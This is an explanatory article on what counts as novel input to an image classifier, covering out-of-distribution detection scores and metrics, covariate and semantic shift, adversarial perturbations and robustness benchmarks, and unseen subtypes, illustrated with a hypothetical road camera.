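# What counts as novel to a classifier: altered pixels, new instances, new classes and new relations

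## What does it mean for an input to be new to a classifier?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, the label set. An image classifier might sort photographs of handwritten digits by numeral, or photographs of road users by type. Engineers train it on photographs that people have already labelled, then use it on unlabelled ones. Some of these differ from the training photographs in ways that lead to errors, and novelty detection aims to identify them before anyone acts on a wrong label.

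An input can be new to a classifier in at least four ways. It may be a familiar image with slightly altered pixels, an unfamiliar member of a familiar class, a member of a class the classifier has no label for, or a group of familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement. The example for all four is a hypothetical road camera with the labels car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian.

### What a classifier learns

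For an image $x$, the camera's neural network computes four numbers, one per class. Practitioners call them logits and write them $f_k(x)$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The camera reports the class with the largest $p$. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over $n$ labelled photographs,

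$$R_{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

where the loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label $y_i$ a low probability. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, spell out the assumption behind this recipe. With enough examples the average approaches the error to expect on future inputs, provided that those inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution; inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD.

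The network therefore learns whatever separates cars from trucks, bicycles and pedestrians, and its training doesn't require it to learn anything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that can only tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

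The classifier also has to assign every image to one of its four classes, because it has no output for "none of these". The four probabilities sum to one for any image, so the largest is never below a quarter. Because the exponential function grows fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes a near-certain probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of its chosen digit was 91%.

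### Why "never seen before" fails as a definition

If an input counts as new whenever it is not in the training set, almost every photograph is new. Sensor noise alone will normally make two frames differ in many pixels, even if the same camera takes them a tenth of a second apart.

A looser test, which counts an image as new only if it falls outside the region that the training images span, also fails. That region is usually defined as the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that once data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely lands outside the hull. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images still fall outside the hull when pixels are replaced with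 the more compact features that a network learns, in a space of 64 dimensions.

How far test images fall outside the convex hull of the training set is more informative than whether they fall outside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a version in which all the pixel values are shuffled. Test images lie outside the hull in both versions, but the unshuffled ones lie much closer to it.

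A usable definition needs a measure of difference and a threshold. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, build a formal framework on the idea that two inputs can count as the same for a given task without matching exactly. Defining these is an old problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and remark that someone still has to specify what counts as deviation and how much is "markedly".

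Whether an input is new to a classifier depends on the space in which one measures. Two images can be close in raw pixels but far apart in a network's internal features. Instead of distance, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an image would add to the diversity of the training set. An input is novel, then, if it differs from past experience by enough to matter under a stated measure and threshold, so the set of novel images changes with the measure.

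### Four pictures from the road camera

A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, if a camera correctly labels a photograph of a grey hatchback "car", and the pixels then change by amounts too small for a person to notice, the camera should still label it "car". A perturbation is adversarial if someone chose it to cause an error, and a corruption if it comes from noise, blur or weather.

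If a manufacturer releases a car model that appears in no training photograph, the camera should still label it "car" without raising an alarm. Operators would soon switch off a camera that raised an alarm at every new bodywork design. We train classifiers so that they can recognize unseen examples of known classes (novel instances).

Suppose a kangaroo crosses the road in front of a camera that can assign only four labels. The kangaroo belongs to a novel class because none of those labels is correct for it. The camera should withhold its label and flag the image for a person or a more cautious system.

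The last example is a truck with a traffic light lying in the back. The training photographs contain many trucks, and many traffic lights upright on poles in the background, but never a traffic light on a truck, so the relation between the two objects is novel. "Truck" is still the correct label, and it is enough if the camera only counts vehicles. But if the same images feed a car that obeys traffic signals, the car could brake for the light on the truck, which governs no traffic, and cause a collision. In that case, the classifier should label the image "truck" and flag the arrangement.

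### Detectors and how to grade them

A detector is a rule that scores how novel each input is and flags any input that scores above a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using only ordinary inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of novel ones. They often choose the value that leaves 95% of ordinary inputs unflagged.

Suppose that the road camera's engineers test a detector on 20 ordinary traffic photographs and 4 photographs of kangaroos. The ordinary photographs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The kangaroos score 10.5, 18.5, 24 and 31. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the 20 ordinary photographs, which is 95%. Two of the four kangaroos also score below 19.5 and pass as traffic. The share of novel inputs that a detector accepts at this setting is its FPR@95, here 50%. (FPR stands for false positive rate. The name makes sense once one knows that the field usually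 counts ordinary inputs as the "positive" ones.)

The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random ordinary one. The test's 4 kangaroos and 20 ordinary inputs form 4 × 20 = 80 pairs. The kangaroos score higher than 10, 18, 20 and 20 of the ordinary inputs, so the AUROC is 68/80, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

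A detector can have a respectable AUROC of 0.85 and still miss half the kangaroos at the threshold above. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If one frame in 10,000 shows a kangaroo, that threshold produces about 500 false alarms for each kangaroo that appears.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Researchers sort the differences between training data and later inputs into two main types. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its correct label, and $P_{\text{tr}}$ and $P_{\text{te}}$ for the distributions in training and in use. Under covariate shift the inputs look different, but the correct labels still come from the label set and follow from the images as before:

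$$P_{\text{tr}}(X)\neq P_{\text{te}}(X),\qquad P_{\text{tr}}(Y\mid X)=P_{\text{te}}(Y\mid X)$$

Tamang and colleagues illustrate this with training photographs of dogs on grass and a later photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

Under semantic shift, some inputs have a correct label that is not in the label set. The surveys share this definition but formalize it differently. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write $P_{\text{tr}}(Y)\neq P_{\text{te}}(Y)$. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, let $P(Y\mid X)$ change and hold $P(X)$ fixed, while Tamang and colleagues let $P(Y\mid X)$ change whether or not $P(X)$ does.

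None of these captures the kangaroo quite as intended. If more bicycles pass the camera in summer, $P(Y)$ changes although no new class has appeared; *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats such reweighting as a separate thing, label shift. And a kangaroo on the road changes the distribution of images, so $P(X)$ can hardly stay fixed. With $\mathcal{Y}$ for the label set, the verbal definition comes down to

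$$P_{\text{te}}(Y\notin\mathcal{Y})>0$$

which fits the further requirement by Yang and colleagues that OOD samples share no labels with the training data.

Under these definitions, the kangaroo is an example of semantic shift and the altered hatchback is an example of covariate shift. The new car model is covariate shift at most, and perhaps no shift if the training set already includes many makes. The truck with the traffic light counts as covariate shift, like fog and blur, because its correct label is in the label set, but it fits poorly there because its texture and lighting are normal. The closest case in Yang and colleagues' survey is contextual anomalies, which they leave outside its scope.

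Classifiers are generally supposed to cope with covariate shift and reject inputs that show semantic shift, though Yang and colleagues say it is controversial whether a detector should also flag covariate shift. Another difficulty is that a shift is a difference between two distributions, while a detector judges a single image. A 1920s fire engine, for example, may be a very rare draw from the same traffic as before. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier can come from a sparse part of the training distribution without any shift.

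### Three common scores

Most detectors for image classifiers reuse numbers that the network computes anyway. The simplest takes the maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x)$$

This can work even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. The digit classifier gave the noise images an average probability of 91%, but it tended to give real digits even higher values, so the two could still be separated with an AUROC of 0.90.

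Softmax discards some information, however. Say the road camera's logits for one image are 10, 4, 1 and 0, and for another 5, −1, −4 and −5. The gaps between the logits are identical, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.997 both times, even though the network responded far more strongly to the first image. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that overall level with the energy score:

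$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=E(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

With the temperature $T$ set to 1, the two images have energies of about −10 and −5, so the second counts as more novel. At this temperature, the log of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit: $\log\max_k p(k\mid x)=E(x)+\max_k f_k(x)$. Liu and colleagues compared a real CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number, which the classifier had no class for. The highest softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

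Their theoretical argument is that training lowers the energy of training images. This is looser than it sounds, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. The experiments are stronger evidence. Across six collections of foreign images, using energy cut the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%, though the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On the house numbers, FPR@95 improved from 48% to 36% while AUROC worsened from 0.919 to 0.910.

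The third score ignores the logits and looks one step earlier, at the list of features $h(x)$ that the network's last layer turns into logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

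$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it. If the features are uncorrelated, a gap of 5 adds 25 to the score along a feature with variance 1, but only 0.25 along a feature with variance 100. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images of house numbers, Lee and colleagues report results equivalent to an FPR@95 of 68% for maximum softmax probability and 45% for this distance. The distance's FPR@95 fell to 4% when they also combined scores from several layers and slightly changed each input before scoring it.

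Li and colleagues object that such scores measure something other than novelty. A low softmax probability means that the network does not strongly favor any known label, and a large feature distance means that its internal representation of the input is unusual. An ordinary car in odd light can produce both results, while a kangaroo may be given a high probability and a typical representation.

### Five names for overlapping problems

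Different research communities have studied this subject under the names anomaly detection, outlier detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces OOD detection to work on novelty detection, which Markou and Singh reviewed in 2003, and to open-set recognition, which it credits to Scheirer and colleagues in 2013. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, though Hendrycks and Gimpel's October 2016 preprint already had "out-of-distribution examples" in its title.

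Yang and colleagues try to distinguish the terms. In their account, anomaly detection covers any departure from a predefined normality, whether covariate or semantic. Novelty detection identifies new classes, which are often then used for further learning. Open-set recognition must also classify the known classes correctly while rejecting unknown ones. OOD detection has the same aim for ordinary classifiers but is usually tested differently. Open-set researchers hide some classes of one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten digits, whereas OOD researchers use other datasets. Outlier detection has no separate training stage and finds the unusual members of a complete dataset.

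Researchers have never used these terms consistently. Two surveys that came out in the same month and share an author define novelty detection differently. Salehi and colleagues define it as open-set recognition with a single known class, while Yang and colleagues allow several known classes. Salehi and colleagues also observe that researchers use "anomaly" and "novelty" interchangeably. When Wang and colleagues tested open-set and OOD methods on each other's benchmarks, the methods that did well on one set of benchmarks tended to do well on the other.

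Some recent papers use an umbrella term. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) places all five under "generalized OOD detection", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adopts the same broad sense for autonomous vehicles and similar machines. The separate vocabularies have made it harder for researchers to recognize the same idea in different fields. Salehi and colleagues found training with a sample of foreign images in three literatures, as "outlier exposure", "background modeling" and a form of semi-supervised anomaly detection, and researchers in each had treated it as new.

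## Is an image with slightly altered pixels novel?

To call a change slight, one needs a distance between images. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and practitioners usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so that one step is 1/255. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write a perturbed image as the original $x$ plus a change $\delta$ whose size stays within a limit $\varepsilon$:

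$$x'=x+\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The subscript $p$ determines how the size of $\delta$ is measured. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single value, so $\varepsilon=4/255$ allows every value in the image to change by up to four steps. With $p=2$, the size is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker chooses an adversarial perturbation within this limit, but noise, blur and snow have no such limit. Snow on a dark car can change some pixel values by 200 steps, and a person will still recognize the car. Both kinds of change are covariate shifts. Karunanayake and colleagues rank such shifts by how far they lie from the training data, and place adversarial images closest.

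### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a very simple classifier is already vulnerable if its inputs have enough dimensions. Suppose that a linear classifier tells cars from trucks by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total $w^\top x$ means "car". A perturbation changes the total by $w^\top\delta$, and the most damaging one moves every value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. If an image had just three values, with weights $m$, $-m$ and $m$, the changes would be $-\varepsilon$, $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, and the total would fall by $3\varepsilon m$. With $n$ values and an average weight of size $m$ it falls by

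$$\varepsilon m n$$

The limit on each value stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the total grows with $n$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=150{,}528$ values. At $\varepsilon=4/255$, with all weights of size $m$, the aligned changes shift the total by about $2{,}361m$. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the shift averages zero with a typical size of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about $6m$. Suppose the photograph of the grey hatchback starts with a total of $1{,}000m$ in favour of "car". Moving each value by two steps in the worst direction subtracts about $1{,}181m$ and changes the answer to "truck". Random changes of two steps would typically move the total by only about $3m$.

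Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference between adversarial and random changes in experiments on handwritten digits. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarially altered digits. When they trained it on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, its error rate on adversarial digits was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

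A deep network has no single list of weights, so the researchers used the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the loss. Shifting the pixels in those directions made a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassify 87% of the perturbed photographs, and it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. A detector that flags images with low softmax probability would therefore tend to miss these images.

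The linear argument is exact only for linear models, and its extension to deep networks is disputed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and behave linearly within each. If local linearity caused the errors, a photograph and its adversarial version should normally share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that a line drawn in the adversarial direction crosses more regions than one drawn in a random direction. This result contradicts the claim that deep networks fail because they are nearly linear around each image, but not the arithmetic showing that many small changes can add up.

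Another explanation, the earliest according to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), is that adversarial images sit in rare, isolated pockets of the input space. It lost support when researchers found that these images fill dense regions. A later explanation is that networks rely on features that do predict the correct class but that a small perturbation can reverse. For example, a faint texture might be more common on trucks than on cars, and a network that relies on it will be accurate on ordinary photographs but easy to mislead.

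High dimension alone is also not enough to produce adversarial examples. If the road camera's boundary between cars and trucks matched the true one, any perturbation that pushed an image of a car across it would make it an image of a truck. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, analyzes this for two linear rules, one learned and one correct. Adversarial examples exist if an image lies farther from the correct boundary than from the learned one, or if the two boundaries meet at a large angle.

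### Near the data and still misclassified

The perturbed hatchback is not novel when measured in pixels, because ordinary photographs of the same car usually differ by more than four steps per value. Even if a detector had the original photograph, it could not separate harmful changes from harmless ones by their distance from it. The aligned perturbation and the random one both move every value by exactly 4/255, so they are equally far from the original under either measure of size above, but the aligned one shifts the total by $2{,}361m$ and the random one by about $6m$.

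The original and altered images can produce very different features inside the network, because the aligned perturbation changes what the network computes. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed using their feature-based Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images as well as images from outside the training distribution. If an adversarial image counts as novel at all, it does so by a measure that depends on the classifier, so the result might differ for another classifier. In practice the results overlap, since Goodfellow and colleagues note that networks with different designs or training sets often misclassify the same adversarial image.

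### How much perturbation current classifiers withstand

The desired response to a perturbation is the correct label, so most research has gone into making classifiers robust. The main technique is adversarial training. For each training photograph, engineers search for the perturbation within the limit that raises the loss most, then train the network to give the original label anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

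Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly when an attacker can choose any perturbation within the limit. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with the same combination of four attacks. In late 2020, it listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. A defence published in 2018 reached 44% accuracy under attack, and the best at the time reached 66%.

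Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the board's 186 defended models with undefended ones. The most robust model on each of three standard collections of photographs scored as follows:

| Collection | Limit per value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
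| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These are the leaderboard's best results as of 2026, but its newest model dates from 2024, so better results may have been published elsewhere. They are also upper limits on accuracy, because an attack outside the standard four could find more errors. The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard fails on more than a third of images when each pixel value may change by up to four steps out of 255.

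Defenses also lower accuracy on unaltered images. The last column overstates this loss, because the best undefended models often have different designs. When Bunzel compared each defended ImageNet model with an undefended one of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 percentage points. For a road camera that is almost never attacked, a defense could therefore lead to more wrong labels overall.

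None of these figures covers corruption such as fog or snow, which changes images by far more than 8/255. A high score within that limit therefore doesn't guarantee one in bad weather. Bunzel warns that accuracy on corrupted images "may tell a different story". Researchers measure it separately, using datasets such as CIFAR-10-C, which consists of artificially degraded versions of ordinary test photographs.

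### The opposite error

A classifier that changes its answer when nothing important has changed is too sensitive. It can also be too invariant, and keep its answer when the object in the picture has become something else. Write $O(x)$ for the label that people would give. The two errors are then

$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x')\neq f(x),\; O(x')=O(x)\qquad\text{invariance: } f(x')=f(x),\; O(x')\neq O(x)$$

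Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the second error with an invertible network, which can turn its final representation back into an image. That representation consists of the logits, which determine the class, and a much larger remainder that does not affect the classification. They combined the logits of one photograph with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image resembled the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first photograph for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate as a common one of the time, and a standard non-invertible network failed in the same way.

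Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, because it requires a network to learn only enough to separate the classes. If windscreen shape alone separated cars from trucks in every training photograph, the road camera could ignore the rest of the vehicle. It would then classify a truck that had a car's windscreen as a car.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small pixel changes that would make people see a different digit in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They altered digits by computer and by hand, then asked 40 people to label the results. When each pixel's value could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the images altered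 by computer and 88% of those altered by hand.

The defended networks did worse than the undefended one. On the computer-altered images that people now read as another digit, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time. A network with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at this limit did so 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. Its answers matched people's on 63% of the 100 computer-altered images and on 12% of the 50 handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the original label stays in place even when people now read the image as another digit.

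Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a small artificial dataset. The true class depends only on the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1, and nearly always has the same sign as the first because whoever assembled the dataset left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost always right on this dataset, and no change smaller than 1 alters its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 can flip the sign of the first feature, and therefore the true class, while the classifier's answer stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature, since it helps to identify an 8 even though a person could draw an 8 with many or few of them.

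The MNIST limit of 0.4 equals 102 steps out of 255, far more than the four or eight steps in the photographic tests. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only collection on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to such large changes. They expect photographic classifiers to show the same problem once their robustness improves. They cite a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 16 steps and makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

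More recent evidence suggests that robust photo classifiers draw their boundaries in different places from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet models with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another model, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted those choices with about 86% accuracy.

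The result near one half is less bad than it sounds, because the average across the four models had to be 50%. Whenever two models give opposite answers, one of them must agree with the person. The experiment does show that none of the four matched people's answers much better than the others. Seventeen other robust models that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time.

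### Why no single radius fits both errors

Choosing $\varepsilon$ means treating every smaller change as irrelevant. Suppose the road camera photographs a distant cyclist whose bicycle covers 240 pixels, or 720 colour values. Someone edits the picture so that the rider appears to be walking, which changes each of those values by 0.2. The edit has a Euclidean size of $0.2\sqrt{720}\approx5.4$ and changes the correct label from "bicycle" to "pedestrian". Changing all 150,528 values in the picture by 4/255 is barely visible and leaves the label the same, but has a larger Euclidean size of about 6.1. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to cover this harmless change therefore also covers the edit that changes the class.

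Measuring the largest change to any one value doesn't solve the problem. By that measure, the edit to the cyclist has size 0.2, or 51 steps, well above 4/255, or 4 steps. But dusk might darken the whole scene by 60 steps without changing what any road user is.

Tramèr and colleagues generalize this. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a different correct class. If engineers make the classifier robust up to a radius of $\varepsilon^*(x)$ or less, larger changes that preserve the correct class may still mislead it. If they choose a larger radius, the classifier must keep its answer for some images whose class has changed. Only a distance measure that puts every image of the same class closer than any image of another class would avoid this conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task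 perfectly. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough, because every new image could take the label of the nearest example.

A pixel-based definition of novelty is therefore limited. A radius such as 4/255 can be useful for a particular attack, but a measure that separated every change that matters from every change that doesn't would already contain the answers the classifier is being trained to learn.

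### Detecting a perturbation instead of classifying it

A classifier that cannot label a perturbed image correctly might still be able to refuse to label it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the difference in difficulty between these two tasks is smaller than it seems, even though refusing only requires the system to notice that something is wrong.

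Tramèr's detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". It is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\varepsilon$. A detector that rejects everything is therefore not robust, because it fails to label the original. Tramèr shows how to turn any robust detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

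Suppose $\varepsilon=8/255$ and an attacker changes a photograph $x$ of the hatchback by at most 4/255, then submits the result, $\hat{x}$. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and returns the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all the images within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

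The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. It also cannot return a wrong label. Any image $x'$ that the search can reach satisfies

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

so it is within 8/255 of the original, where the detector either rejects or gives the correct label. If the detector meets the condition on 75% of photographs at 8/255, the classifier is robust on at least 75% at 4/255. Engineers use the same principle to repair garbled messages: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

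The construction also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector for distance $\varepsilon$ by rejecting an input whenever some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it would receive a different label. However, the detector's accuracy on unaltered photographs may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. It also doesn't supply a usable classifier, because searching every image within 4/255 of another is computationally intractable for a deep network. It applies only when the size of an attack is measured by a true distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that alter one patch of the image and are measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed. A detector also achieves the same robust accuracy as a classifier at twice the radius, which may be useful.

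Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. If this were true, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 would also exist, though it might be very slow. The best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers more robust than the best of the time. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose claimed result was equivalent to a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy, when the best classifier reached 59%.

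The detectors' claims could still hold if slow classifiers can be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but he points to evidence that the amount of training data limits robustness, not computing power, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. Most of the 12 claims also rested on tests against a few fixed attacks, and many proposed detectors later failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Where researchers had proved robustness mathematically, the figures fitted the theorem closely, at 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

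Corruptions are a different matter, because nobody chooses snow or blur to evade a particular detector. They also leave traces that a detector can measure without knowing what is in the picture. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) separate each image into a smooth version and the fine detail that remains. They then train a model on ordinary images to estimate how probable the detail is, given the smooth version:

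$$p(x_{\text{detail}}\mid x_{\text{smooth}})$$

Blur removes detail that the model predicts around the edges of a car, and sensor noise adds detail where the bodywork should be even. Viviers and colleagues report that they accurately detected such degradations on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Their score measures the condition of the image, not whether a classifier would get it wrong, so it could flag a blurred hatchback that the road camera still labels "car".

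## When does a new example of a known class count as novel?

Nearly every vehicle that the road camera labels correctly in use is a novel instance, but some differ from the training photographs much more than others. Another picture of a common hatchback, taken by the same camera on the same road, differs least. A 1920s fire engine differs more, because the training set contains few or no trucks of that kind. A car lying upside down in a ditch has an unfamiliar viewpoint and background, and a drawing of a car lacks the texture and lighting of a photograph. The correct label for each is still "car" or "truck".

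Even the effect of new photographs from the same source is hard to measure. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) describes another team's attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set with new images. A wide range of classifiers scored 11–14% lower on the new set. Other researchers then found statistical biases in how the team had built it, and estimated that correcting for them would reduce the drop to 3.6%. By that estimate, most of the drop came from how the team had selected the photographs.

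### Unseen subtypes

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested whether a network that learned the class "dog" from poodles and terriers, for example, would recognize a Dalmatian. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones and randomly divided the original classes in each group between training and testing. Their Living-17 task has 17 groups, such as "ape" and "bear", with four original classes each, and their Entity-30 task has 30 groups of eight. Because all the images come from one dataset, a different camera or collection method can't explain a loss of accuracy on the test classes.

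The networks did well on new photographs of familiar subtypes, but in most cases their accuracy fell by more than 30% on unfamiliar ones. Santurkar and colleagues also tested people. They showed them example images from two groups without naming the groups, then asked them to sort images of the unfamiliar subtypes. People's accuracy fell only slightly, and on Living-17 and Entity-30 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar subtypes but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

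The network's last layer caused part of the drop in accuracy. When Santurkar and colleagues retrained only that layer on images of the new subtypes, accuracy rose considerably, so the network already computed features that could separate the classes. Accuracy was still lower than that of a network trained entirely on the new subtypes. Adversarial training and other methods designed for perturbed images increased the share of accuracy the network kept on the new subtypes by no more than a few percentage points.

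*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests networks that learn what the images of each class look like, not just what separates the classes. These generative networks assign a new image to the class under which it is most probable. In the paper's tests, they were more accurate on unfamiliar subtypes than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on familiar subtypes, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The ordinary networks date from the 2020 study, so the comparison doesn't show how generative networks compare with newer classifiers.

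### New backgrounds and viewpoints

Photographs usually show objects upright, from the front and in their normal surroundings. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a test set designed to remove these regularities. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes it as 50,000 photographs of everyday objects in 313 categories. Paid online workers took them with a mobile app, varying the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. The best classifiers of the time scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

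Such a large drop could have had another cause, such as poor lighting in the workers' homes. Barbu and colleagues addressed this by measuring the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint separately, and found that accuracy recovered when all three were favourable. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the study, praised this experiment.

Clutter around the object explains part of the loss. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* cites a gain of 20 to 30 points when classifiers receive only the object instead of the whole scene. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain. That figure subtracts the largest gain, 30 points, from the larger original loss, 45 points. With an original loss of 40 points, the remaining gap would be 10.

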